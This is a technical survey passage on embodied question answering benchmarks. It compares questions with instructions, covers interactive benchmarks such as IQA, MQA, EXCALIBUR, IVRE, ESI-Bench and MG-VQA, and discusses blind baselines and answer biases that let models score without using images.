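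Das and colleagues' best example of how a question differs from an instruction is "How many rooms contain chairs?" To answer it, the agent has to find every room, recognise chairs, add one for each room rather than each chair, avoid counting a room twice and stop when no rooms remain. The question mentions none of these steps, whereas the instruction "Visit every room and count the ones with chairs" would state most of them. But the question fits none of EmbodiedQA's nine templates, so it does not appear in the benchmark.

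To answer "Do we need to buy milk?", an agent has to check the fridge. It also needs to know how much milk the household drinks and when someone will next go shopping, which it can't learn from the house alone. A functional program can't compute the answer from a list of objects and positions. *Is the House Ready For Sleeptime* addresses a milder version of this problem, in which the answer depends on the states of several objects. It uses a language model to propose which states people would agree on, then checks the proposals in a user study.

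People want robots to answer such questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer* (2025) presents a dataset of user questions, including a category on what needs doing around the house, with the example "Does the rug need to be vacuumed?" Even the physical actions needed to find an answer may not be feasible. The grocery-reminder robot in *Don't Forget to Buy Milk* (2022) only had to look at items on tables, because opening cupboards and the fridge was beyond the scope of the work.

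"Find out the colour of the car and report it" is grammatically an instruction, but it calls for the same response as "What colour is the car?" The logician Lennart Åqvist proposed, as *Questions* explains, that to ask a question is to command the hearer to make the speaker know the answer. Habgood-Coote counts the idea that asking directs the hearer to answer as part of the "default view" of asking. So grammar can't separate questions from instructions. By the definitions above, the sentence about the car is a question because it doesn't specify which report would be correct.

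An instruction can also contain a question. Some of RoboFollow's instructions have the form "if A then do B else do C", so the robot has to determine whether A is true and show its answer by doing B or C.

### Instructions that ask for more than a question

The best counterexample to premise 1 is ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in AI2-THOR rooms. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) generated 8,055 demonstrations of tasks such as cleaning, heating and stacking objects, averaging 50 steps each. Online workers then wrote 25,743 descriptions of them, each with an overall goal and step-by-step directions.

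The goal "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" doesn't mention a knife or a microwave, but the agent has to find both. It has to pick up the knife, slice the potato, heat a slice and put it on the counter, choosing from 13 actions and marking the pixels of each object it handles. At the end, the simulator checks four conditions: a potato is in slices, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. If the agent heats the slice but leaves it in the microwave, it meets two of the four conditions and fails the task.

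Mistakes in following an instruction can also be permanent. An agent told to put a clean apple in the fridge can't recover if it slices the only apple in the kitchen. In EmbodiedQA, a wrong turn wastes a few actions but doesn't change the answer.

The best 2019 baseline model on ALFRED completed 4.0% of test tasks in rooms it had trained in, and no model completed more than 0.5% in new rooms, where people completed 91%. A model given only the goal completed 0.1% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 2.7% for one given only the step-by-step directions, so working out the missing steps was a large part of the problem. A model without images completed at most 0.2%, so regularities in the text help much less on ALFRED than on EQA v1.

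ALFRED still tests something different from embodied question answering. Its agents have to find objects but never have to report a fact, and their low scores reflect difficulty with handling objects as well as planning. Researchers still use it, and *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven ALFRED tasks with a limit of 200 steps. Vague instructions have also become a recognised feature of benchmarks. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) compares benchmarks on whether they include such instructions and dialogue in which the agent obtains information, among other characteristics.

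### Both kinds of task in one benchmark

Comparing ALFRED with EQA v1 also means comparing different rooms, controls and models. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both questions and instructions under the same rules, using 328 tasks in 125 scenes. The model has at most 24 steps per task. At each step it receives images from the agent's camera and picks from a list of movements, interactions and possible answers.

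Two of the five task types are questions, one about attributes such as colour and one about spatial properties such as size and distance. The other three are finding a place or object, handling objects, and dealing with people, for example by delivering something. GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 19 models. The last column below roughly corrects for guessing by dividing the model's lead over the random agent by the largest lead possible.

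| Task type | Random agent | GPT-4o | People | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute questions | 11.58% | 35.79% | 98.95% | 27% |
| Spatial questions | 7.69% | 32.69% | 92.31% | 27% |
| Navigation | 3.45% | 31.03% | 96.55% | 29% |
| Object interaction | 0.00% | 10.11% | 97.75% | 10% |
| Social interaction | 2.94% | 11.76% | 100.00% | 9% |

GPT-4o scored higher on the questions than on any other type of task, but after the correction it did no better on them than on navigation. It did much worse on interaction tasks with or without the correction. About 40% of its actions on those tasks were attempts to interact with something, and fewer than 10% of those attempts worked. People interacted half as often and succeeded 97% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are out of date, and the social score rests on only four successes. The results are still evidence against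 the idea that questions are generally harder than instructions.

An episode ends immediately if an agent answers a question wrongly, but an agent instructed to pick up a cup can keep trying until it runs out of steps. Cheng and colleagues found that models often answered before they had explored enough, and attributed this to overconfidence.

QAit shows more directly what makes a question difficult, because it involves no images or physical handling. Yuan and colleagues replaced the names in attribute questions with made-up words, as in "Is ghargh edible?", so that agents couldn't rely on what they already know about, for example, apples. The question doesn't specify how to test whether the ghargh is edible, so the agent has to work out that it should find it, pick it up and try to eat it.

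In a house with a fixed floor plan, the best agent trained on an unlimited supply of new games correctly answered 28.0% of location questions, 69.2% of existence questions and 51.4% of attribute questions. People answered all of them correctly. In the location episodes where the agent had reached the information it needed, its accuracy was 100%. Its failures on location questions therefore came from the search, which supports premise 3.

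QAit also shows that an agent can answer correctly without investigating. When trained on only a few games, agents reached 100% accuracy on the attribute questions in those games while gathering almost none of the relevant information, because they had memorised the answers. These were small models from 2019, and current language models might do far better.

EmbodiedLab applies the same idea to a simulated laboratory, where a robot arm has to carry out experiments to answer questions such as how concentrated an acid is. Gao and colleagues scored more than the answer so that guessing would not work. The result must be within a set tolerance, every reading the agent cites must come from an instrument it used in that episode, and the bench must be back in order. The strongest of seven agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the 35 tasks.

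On five of the tasks, the researchers also carried out every operation for the agent. Three agents' scores rose from at most 20% to at least 70%. Telling agents the method instead did not raise any of their scores. The main obstacle on those tasks was the physical handling that manipulation benchmarks usually test with instructions. This is further evidence against premise 4.

Conversely, EQA-Decision puts the choice of an action into a question. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision*, argue that most earlier datasets stop at describing what is visible. Theirs has over four million question–answer pairs from simulators, robot recordings and first-person videos. The separate test set has 2,118 items, including 522 that ask for an "instant decision", such as what to do next at a given moment in a task. GPT-5 grades most types of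 answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, and the researchers convert the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Describing a static scene | Instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.70 | 47.56 |
| GPT-5 | 70.74 | 62.25 |
| RoboDecision-8B (Gong and colleagues' own model) | 81.55 | 69.93 |

All three models are better at describing a scene than at choosing an action, though GPT-5's scores may be less reliable because it was also the grader. The two skills seem partly separate. When Gong and colleagues left the decision questions out of RoboDecision's training, its instant-decision score fell to 55.84, while its static-scene score stayed about the same (81.71).

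Despite its name, EQA-Decision is a question benchmark by the definitions above. The model describes an action but nobody carries it out, so a plausible answer earns the same credit whether or not a robot could perform the action. The reference answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of recorded activity, so a sensible action that differs from the recording may lose points.

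## Changing the scene to find the answer

An EmbodiedQA agent can only move and look, so the answer to its question must be visible somewhere in the house. It cannot open a closed fridge to check for milk. Other benchmarks let the agent act on the scene. They differ in interactivity, the degree to which the agent's actions change what it sees or the state of the scene.

| What the agent can do | What its actions change | Where the answer is at the start | Example |
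|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | Only the view | In plain sight from some spot | What colour is the car? |
| Open containers | A door or drawer, between two fixed states | Behind the door | Is there lettuce in the fridge? |
| Handle objects | Where things lie, sometimes by accident | Under other objects, or in a property such as weight | How many cans are in the bin? |
| Run experiments | A set-up the agent arranges to see what happens | Nowhere yet, since the revealing event has not happened | Which of these objects switch the machine on? |

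When an agent can move objects and not just a camera, its earlier views may be out of date, because each action *a*_t turns the scene *s*_t into a new one, *s*_(t+1) = *f*(*s*_t, *a*_t).

### Kitchens with closed doors

*IQA* introduced a dataset, IQUAD V1, for agents that can open things. It uses 30 AI2-THOR kitchens, 25 for training and five for testing. Each of its more than 75,000 questions comes with its own arrangement of the movable objects, and there are three types:

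- existence, such as "Is there an apple in the kitchen?"
- counting, such as "How many forks are present in the scene?"
- spatial relationship, such as "Is there lettuce in the fridge?"

The training set has 25,600 questions of each type. The paper lists 640 test questions of each type, while Ai2, the institute that hosts the project, lists 1,440 on its web page.

The agent can step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 90 degrees, tilt its camera, and open or close an object. The open command works on any cabinet that is in view and within a metre, so the agent needs no manual skill. The task is hard because the agent must know which doors to open. A test kitchen contains 41 objects on average, 16 of them interactive, and to be sure that there is no apple, the agent must look everywhere an apple could be.

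The researchers also balanced the answers so that agents couldn't score well by guessing. For every question, they generated scenes with each possible answer, so the fridge holds lettuce in one version of the kitchen and none in another. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on existence questions, 25% on counting questions (which have four possible answers) and 50% on spatial questions. They could do this because AI2-THOR let them move objects, whereas EQA v1's houses came already furnished, so its filter could only discard questions with lopsided answers.

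### How HIMN works

The same paper presents an agent for the task, the Hierarchical Interactive Memory Network (HIMN). Its modules share a memory laid out as a grid over the kitchen floor. For each cell, the memory stores the probability that each kind of object is there, the probability that the floor is free to walk on, whether the agent has inspected the cell, and whether it has tried to go there. The agent updates only the cells near it, so what it found on the far side of the room stays in memory for hundreds of steps.

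A planner takes in the question, the current image and the nearby part of the memory, and picks one of 32 commands. Twenty-five of them send the agent to a cell in a five-by-five grid in front of it, four turn the camera, two open or close an object, and one ends the search with an answer. Five other modules carry the commands out:

- The navigator computes the shortest path to the chosen cell and recomputes it as new images reveal obstacles.
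- The scanner turns the camera up, down, left or right and passes each image to the detector.
- The detector recognises objects, estimates how far away they are and enters them in the memory.
- The manipulator opens or closes the object.
- The answerer combines the question, the current image and the whole memory, and chooses an answer.

In a sample run on the question "Is there bread in the room?", the agent starts with "yes" and "no" about equally likely. As it moves around the kitchen table without seeing bread, the probability of "no" slowly rises. At step 39 the detector finds bread and marks it on the grid, but the planner can't respond until the navigator finishes moving to a cell and returns control at step 45. The planner then reads the grid and ends the search with "yes".

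The researchers first trained the modules separately, with perfect stand-ins for the others, and then trained them together. They trained the planner by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer, smaller rewards for covering new parts of the room, and penalties for wrong answers, time taken and impossible actions.

### Where HIMN loses points

The scores below date from 2018 and come from the five unseen kitchens. The lower rows are ablations, in which researchers replace or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

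| Agent | Existence | Counting | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Standard reinforcement learner, given correct object labels | 48.6% | 24.5% | 49.8% |
| HIMN | 68.5% | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| HIMN, given correct object labels and distances | 86.6% | 35.3% | 70.9% |
| The same, also given perfect routes | 88.6% | 48.4% | 72.5% |
| The same, with the question hidden from the planner | 50.0% | 24.5% | 50.3% |
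| The same, without training on which actions are possible | 49.8% | 24.8% | 50.0% |
| People (small sample) | 90% | 80% | 90% |

HIMN did much better than the standard learner, which failed to learn the task. The researchers suspect that, without a lasting record of the objects it had passed, the standard learner had no incentive to remember them. But on counting questions HIMN beat guessing by only about five points, and it took an average of 926 steps per question, compared with 82 for people.

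Correct object labels and distances added 18 points on existence questions and brought HIMN almost level with people, so most of its mistakes on those questions came from perception. Adding perfect routes then helped little except on counting questions, where accuracy rose 13 points. This makes sense because the agent can confirm that an object exists by seeing it once, but it has to search everywhere to count reliably. Even with both kinds of help, the agent got fewer than half the counts right, so the planner and answerer also made mistakes. Spatial questions stayed at 72.5% at least partly because the memory is flat, so a bowl on top of the fridge and a bowl inside it are stored in the same cell.

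When the question was hidden from the planner, the agent's performance fell to chance, although the answerer still received the question. The researchers conclude that the planner uses the question to decide where to go. Without a question about the fridge, they say, nothing prompts the planner to open it, so it will probably keep exploring.

The episode lengths don't quite fit that account. On existence questions, the agent stopped after 151 steps when the planner didn't have the question, compared with 619 when it did. It seems to have learned to answer early and accept even odds of being right. In the last ablation, the planner had the question but was no longer trained on which of the 32 commands were possible at each moment. More than half its actions failed, and it also scored at chance. Since a failure in training can also produce a chance score, the score alone isn't enough to conclude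 that the missing information was the cause. The safest reading is that this agent could not learn to search without knowing what it was searching for.

### Objects in the way

Opening a fridge always reveals its shelves, but pushing a pile of objects may not reveal what is underneath. In *MQA*, a paper on "manipulation question answering", Deng, Guo and colleagues (2020) put a simulated robot arm over a bin of household objects and asked how many there were of one kind. The robot could push at any point in one of eight directions, or stop. It then answered from two images, one taken before the first push and one after the last.

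Deng and colleagues trained the robot with a reward for uncovering the kind of object the question asked about. They calculated how covered each of these targets was as one minus its visible area divided by its full area, so a pair of scissors with a quarter of its area showing is 0.75 covered. They considered a bin simple enough for the question to be answered once every target was at most 0.2 covered. One version of the reward used the average over all targets, and another used only the most covered target.

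The dataset also has existence, spatial and logical questions, but Deng and colleagues tried only the counting ones.

| Policy | 20 objects | 35 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 27.7% | 30.8% | 27.4% |
| Reward for average uncovering | 47.7% | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Reward for the most buried target | 44.6% | 42.4% | 52.9% |

The learned policies clearly beat random pushing, but that is a weak comparison. The collection has 60 objects, three each of 20 kinds, and the fullest bins hold 50 of them. If the researchers drew the 50 at random, the chance that all three of a given kind are in the bin is (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58), or 57%. A robot that always answered "three" for a full bin, without touching it, would therefore be right 57% of the time. By the same calculation, always answering "one" would be right 46% of the time with 20 objects, and always answering "two"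 would be right 43% of the time with 35. These figures are approximate, since Deng and colleagues report a more even spread of answers overall than the calculation implies. Still, they are about as high as the best learned scores, so the experiment is poor evidence that pushing produced the answers.

The robot did not remember its earlier pushes and sometimes kept repeating a useless one. In *Scene Graph for Active Exploration in Cluttered Scenario*, Deng, Sima and colleagues (2022) replaced the two images with a list of objects and their relations. The robot updates this list after every action and reads the answer off the final version.

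*Embodied Referring Expression for Manipulation Question Answering in Interactive Environment* (Sima, Tan and Liu, 2022) moved the task from a bin to simulated rooms. Its benchmark, REMQA, has 4,072 questions in 120 AI2-THOR rooms, such as "Is there a cup in the cabinet above the coffee machine?" To answer this one, the agent has to reach the coffee machine, identify the right cabinet among several, and open it with an arm. The physical part is simplified, because the simulator opens the cabinet once the arm is near it.

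Their agent scored 54.0% on existence questions, 55.9% on counting and 28.4% on spatial questions, compared with 48.8%, 51.0% and 21.6% for an agent built for IQA. The spatial questions have yes/no answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The agent probably scored lower because Sima and colleagues counted an answer only if the agent had also reached and identified the right object, which it did about 60% of the time. If so, when it found the object, it answered roughly nine out of ten existence and counting questions correctly but only 48% of the spatial ones, which is no better than guessing.

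### Exploring before the question

In all these benchmarks the agent gets the question before exploring. *EXCALIBUR* (Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order. An agent explores a simulated house for 2,500 steps without a goal and then answers 20 questions. Now that it knows the questions, it can explore the house again for as long as it chooses and then answer them a second time.

Some questions are about weight, such as whether a pot is lighter than the laptop in the living room. The agent cannot tell this from camera images, so it chooses how much force to use in each grasp and can judge an object's weight by the force needed to lift it. By default, objects of the same kind in AI2-THOR mostly weigh the same, so an agent could memorise that laptops outweigh cups. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues multiplied each object's weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 in every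 house.

The score rewards a good first attempt and a quick second one:

`ExQA = Acc_exp + (Acc_ref − Acc_exp) × exp(−k × T3)`

`Acc_exp` is accuracy after free exploration, `Acc_ref` is accuracy after the return visit, and `T3` is the number of steps that visit took. Zhu and colleagues chose *k* to suit human pace. The published human scores imply that *k* is about 0.0005, so an improvement that takes around 1,400 steps counts half as much as an immediate one.

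| Who answered, in hand-designed houses | After free exploration | After the return visit | Steps in the visit | ExQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the questions | 49.2% | 49.2% | None | 49.2% |
| Best trained agent | 53.5% | 56.3% | 212 | 55.9% |
| People in virtual reality | 63.6% | 87.1% | 759 | 79.4% |
| People allowed to rewatch their exploration | 81.3% | 94.3% | 782 | 90.1% |

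The best agent gained four points from 2,500 steps of exploration and three more from going back. People gained more than 23 points from going back, because they then knew what to pick up. Their scores rose from 63.6% to 81.3% when they had a video of their own visit, which shows that their weak point was memory. The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning in 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

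### Designing the experiment

*Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces IVRE, an environment in which the agent has to produce evidence itself, whereas lifting a pot reveals a property that the pot already had. IVRE borrows CLEVR's coloured shapes and a machine from child psychology that lights up when at least one object on it is a "Blicket", a made-up word for an object with that power. Each episode has nine objects, one to four of which are Blickets. The agent sees four demonstrations, then runs up to ten trials, placing any combination of objects on the machine.

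If the machine lights up with a yellow cylinder and a red cube on it, at least one of them is a Blicket. If it still lights up with only the cylinder on it, the cylinder is a Blicket, but the cube still has to be tested alone.

There are 255 possible sets of one to four Blickets among nine objects. A trial has two outcomes, so at best it halves the number of remaining sets, and reliably identifying the right one takes at least eight trials or demonstrations. Four demonstrations and ten trials are therefore enough, but they leave little room for uninformative ones.

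| Agent | Solved after the demonstrations | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learner, given object descriptions | 13.6% | 46.0% |
| Best reinforcement learner, given images | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 (an early version), given object descriptions | 10% | 26% |
| Hand-written program testing one object at a time | 1.5% | 83.8% |
| People | 33.3% | 98.2% |

The hand-written program keeps a list of every set of Blickets consistent with the results so far, and tests the object whose status is most uncertain. It has an advantage over the learners because its programmers built in the rule that a single Blicket is enough to light the machine. A second program kept the same list but chose its trials at random, and it solved only 34.2%, so reasoning correctly from the evidence was not enough without choosing sensible experiments.

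More recent models do much better on a smaller version of the problem. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a text description of four objects and a machine. The learner has to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs any one of them or all of them at once.

| Who explored | "Any one" rule solved | "All together" rule solved |
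|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

The "all together" rule is harder because a success with two objects on the machine is consistent with several explanations, and only testing each object alone can rule them out. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier language-model agents as failing on such rules but reliably finding "any one" rules. GPT-5, no longer a leading model, had largely overcome this problem and needed slightly fewer tests than the average successful person (10.4 versus 11.2). The test involves no images or physical manipulation, so it isolates the choice of experiment.

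Samiei and colleagues also tested whether choosing the trials matters, or only seeing the results. Under the "all together" rule, 69% of people who ran their own trials identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who saw the same evidence in a recording of another person's trials. A third group proposed trials but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. Planning an experiment helps when the result answers the question the person had in mind.

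### Current models that can act on the scene

*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,081 tasks that require looking, walking and handling objects in simulated rooms with working physics. For example, a model might have to find out whether a glass contains a chestnut. Without instructions, models tried walking behind the glass, looking in from above, picking it up and pouring it out.

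Hong and colleagues tested each model on the same tasks under different conditions. In one, the model answered from a single starting view. In another, it chose its own actions, up to 30 steps. In a third, an oracle gave it the views along an ideal sequence of actions, so it did not have to choose what to do.

| Task | GPT-5: one view / own actions / ideal views | Gemini 3.1: one view / own actions / ideal views | People: own actions |
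|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of rigid containers | 45.0 / 42.5 / 95.0% | 47.5 / 67.5 / 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Stacking and stability | 34.8 / 62.9 / 86.5% | 38.2 / 78.7 / 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Whether objects touch | 40.0 / 64.2 / 90.0% | 60.8 / 70.0 / 74.2% | 88.3% |
| Counting partly hidden objects | 3.3 / 13.3 / 56.7% | 3.3 / 10.0 / 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Geometric arrangement | 25.3 / 26.0 / 26.0% | 27.5 / 27.5 / 44.6% | 74.3% |

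On most tasks the models could answer correctly from good views but failed to find those views on their own, which Hong and colleagues call "action blindness". Being able to act did not improve GPT-5's performance on containers. Thirty views from a random walk didn't help either, and sometimes lowered the score. The last row is an exception, since models could not tell whether three objects formed an equilateral triangle even from the ideal spot. Models given the ideal views also don't have to decide when to stop, so the gap between the second and third figures includes errors in stopping as well as in choosing views.

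Models tended to commit to an answer early and with high confidence, whatever they had seen, whereas people looked for a view that might prove them wrong. *ParallelWorld* (2026), a later work on the benchmark, has a model imagine the results of possible actions and keep exploring until its confidence passes 0.8 or it reaches 15 steps. This stopping rule is unreliable if confidence doesn't track the evidence.

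In ESI-Bench, a model only has to name an action for the simulator to carry it out. In *MG-VQA* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026), actions can fail again. The model directs a simulated arm whose grasps can slip and whose pushes can scatter other objects. The benchmark's 600 questions concern heaps of up to 15 objects on a table, a modern counterpart of the MQA bin. For three of the four question types, at most 10% of the target is visible in the starting image. A policy that never looks at the scene and answers "0", "no" or "none of the above" scores 32.7%.

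| Model | Image only | With tools for locating objects | With grasping and pushing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.0% | 42.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.2% | 40.3% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 40.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 40.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 38.7% | 35.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.7% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.3% | 34.2% | 41.5% |
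| GLM 5.3 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 40.8% |

The results in the first two columns are close to the blind policy's, so the questions require touching the scene. Those in the last column depend mostly on whether the model kept digging. On counting questions, GPT-6 Astra typically made five grasps or pushes, while Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen and Gemma typically made none and answered from what was visible. Even with the arm, the eight models together found a named object only 30.3% of the time when it was on the table.

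Bhat and colleagues also credit GPT-6 Astra's success to its recovery from failed grasps. After a slipped grasp, which can shift the pile, GPT-6 Astra requested a new description of the scene before its next push 98.8% of the time. That habit can't fully explain performance, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10.5% of cases and still came second. Persistence isn't enough either. Repeated prompts to search under things raised Kimi K3's score from 56.7% to 66.0%, but Claude Opus 4.8 moved more objects and stayed at 41.5%.

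The grasping tool works out how to close the gripper, so these scores measure how well a model chooses what to move and when, but leave out much of the skill of moving it. In EmbodiedLab's simulated laboratory, where a model has to operate the robot and its instruments, Gao and colleagues measured a success rate of 35.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but GPT-6 Astra clearly has not mastered physical investigation in general.

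Bhat and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra study how the models had failed and write a program to generate harder scenes. On the resulting 40 questions, five models scored between 17.5% and 27.5%, with GPT-6 Astra at 25.0%. With so few questions, the order of the models means little. The scenes looked tidy, with flat boxes set well apart, so models concluded that nothing could be underneath them, but some hid small cubes. GPT-6 Astra also repeatedly judged a long box lying down to be larger than a tall bottle standing up, because the camera looked straight down and hid the bottle's height.

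## Whether the answer depends on what the agent sees

Embodied benchmarks are called multimodal because an agent may receive text, colour images, depth measurements, the position of its own camera and sometimes a person's gestures. "Multimodal" can mean either that a benchmark supplies several kinds of input or that a system needs them to answer the questions. Anyone can check the first by opening the benchmark's files, but checking the second requires removing an input and measuring how far the score falls.

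A benchmark can let an agent explore an environment without making the answers depend on what the agent sees. EQA v1 gives an agent a camera and a house to walk around in, but a model could answer half of the questions from their text alone.

### Questions with a pointing finger

*EQA-MX* (Islam, Gladstone and colleagues, 2024) adds gestures to the usual text and images. In its simulator, a human figure asks a question while looking at an object, pointing at it, or both. Three cameras show the scene from the speaker's position, from an observer's position and from above. The wording also varies, since a lamp on the speaker's left may be on the observer's right.

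The dataset has over 8 million samples in eight tasks. The answering system doesn't move. Islam and colleagues use "embodied" to refer to the body of the person asking the question, whereas in EmbodiedQA it refers to the agent that moves through the house.

To find out whether the gestures mattered, they compared scenes in which the figure gestures with scenes that have no figure at all.

| Task | No person | Pointing only | Gaze only | Both |
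|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object the speaker means | 26.7% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| State the object's colour | 24.0% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Judge whether words and gesture refer to the same object | 56.8% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Say whether an object is present | 51.0% | 53.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Count objects | 9.9% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 11.9% |

The first three tasks need the gesture. If there are two balls in view, nobody can answer "What colour is that ball?" from the words and the picture alone. Gestures add little to the last two tasks, where the question already describes what to look for. The model used for this comparison was also poor at those two tasks, whereas ViLT, another model in the same paper, scored 90% on whether an object is present.

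The experiment tests only the gestures, because the model had the camera images in every condition.

### Answering with a blindfold on

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that uses only the text of the question. It turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and passes the average to a linear classifier, which picks one of the 72 answers in the dataset. The model ignores word order, and it scored 50.3% on EQA v1.

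A second model, which involved no training, looked up the same question in the training data, or the most similar one, and gave the most common answer there. It scored 48.5%. This worked because all but six of the 933 test questions also appear in the training set, and many of them still had lopsided answer distributions after the entropy filter. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored only 17.2%, so the models were exploiting patterns specific to each question.

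The first model answered 53.3% of colour questions and 51.7% of location questions correctly, but only 9.1% of preposition questions. Preposition questions make up about 2% of the training set, and their answers are more evenly spread.

Anand and colleagues also tested how much the images could help if navigation were perfect, by giving an answering module the last five images from the shortest path to the target. The module from EmbodiedQA scored 55.9%, and a version that read the question as a bag of words scored 56.5%. These scores were about six points higher than answering without entering the house. Agents that had to find their own way lost that advantage, except when they started very close to the target.

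### Removing one input at a time

*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) argues that researchers had been comparing their agents with baselines that were too weak, such as random actions or a constant answer. A fairer baseline is the same network with one input missing. Thomason and colleagues replaced that input with zeros and retrained the network, keeping its size and design the same.

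They first tested the answering modules separately from navigation, in houses and kitchens that were new to the models:

| What the model received | EQA v1 | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Visual input and question | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Visual input only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Nothing (commonest answer) | 19.8% | 41.7% |

On EQA v1, a model given images but not the question was right 44% of the time. The images came from the end of the correct route, where the target is close to the camera, so a prominent colour or a recognisable type of room was often enough to narrow down the answer.

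The full model leads the question-only model by 15 points here, compared with about six in Anand and colleagues' experiment. Both groups used the same kind of module and images from the correct route, so the difference probably comes from how they trained the module.

The IQUAD scores are not comparable with those in the original *IQA* paper, where the agent HIMN had to explore the kitchen and open cabinets. HIMN's scores on the three question types average 52.5%. Thomason and colleagues removed the exploration by giving the model an overhead map with the true position of every object, as if the agent had already visited every spot and opened every door. The 88.3% therefore measures only how well the model reads an answer off a complete map.

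The more useful IQUAD result is the blind model's score of 41.7%, which equals the average of the guessing rates for the three question types. Because IQUAD's answers are balanced, the model did no better from the question text alone than it would have by guessing.

Thomason and colleagues then ran the same test on navigation. Every navigator knew its previous action and which actions were possible, so even a blind one could tell when a wall was in front of it. In the AI2-THOR task, the agent had to approach a fridge, a microwave or a rubbish bin. The first two columns of scores show success rates. The EQA v1 column shows the distance left to the target, so lower is better.

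| What the navigator received | Room-to-Room | AI2-THOR | EQA v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 19.6% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |
| Text only | 22.1% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |
| Images only | 16.6% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Neither | 17.1% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |

On Room-to-Room, the navigator without images beat the one given both images and language. On EQA v1, the navigator without the question finished slightly closer to the target than the one given both inputs. Only the AI2-THOR task clearly required both.

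The Room-to-Room result depends on the training method, though. The navigators in the table had trained only on correct paths. When Thomason and colleagues let them follow their own choices during training, the full model succeeded in 21.8% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 13.9% for text only and 13.3% for images only. When a blind baseline wins, the cause may be a weakness in the training as well as a bias in the dataset.

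### Wrong pictures

Another way to test whether a model uses its images is to train it normally and then swap the images at test time. Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (*Look and Answer the Question*, 2022) did both experiments on MP3D-EQA, the scanned-home version of EmbodiedQA.

| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With images | Correct images | 38.0% |
| Without images | No images | 36.2% |
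| With images | Images from a different house or room | 26.6% |
| With images | Black images | 24.6% |
| With images | Random noise | 21.1% |

The model trained with images did use them, since it lost 11 points when it got pictures of the wrong place. Location questions were an exception, because accuracy on them stayed at 22.2% even with wrong or black images. Overall, the first two rows show that images added less than two points, because the model had learned to take from them information that it could have inferred almost as well from the question.

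More capable models have not removed the problem. On the exploration part of *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with human-written questions, versions of GPT-4 with and without images scored only 6.3 points apart. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) reports 45.5% for an agent that chose its own route and 45.4% for its blind control.

### What a blind test can miss

Designers now often check a benchmark by giving a language model its questions without the images. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark on remembering first-person recordings, passes this check. Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on its four-option questions, where chance is 25%.

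But that result shows only how well the model could guess without training on the benchmark. It might do better after learning patterns in the questions and answers, as Anand and colleagues' simple classifier did. To measure this, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide the test questions into five parts. They train a text-only model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part.

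On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of rooms, this raised Qwen2-7B's score without the videos from 24.7% to 42.7%. One reason is that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions.

These patterns can make a model appear to understand space better than it does. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions built from the same templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7), so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing the video. When they removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics, the gap between scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged.

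Lucky guesses also inflate blind scores, and repeating the questions helps reveal them. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra answered 522 questions three times each without the pictures or video. It got 67 right at least once, but only four right all three times. Many of the 67 had two possible answers, so a blind guess was often enough.

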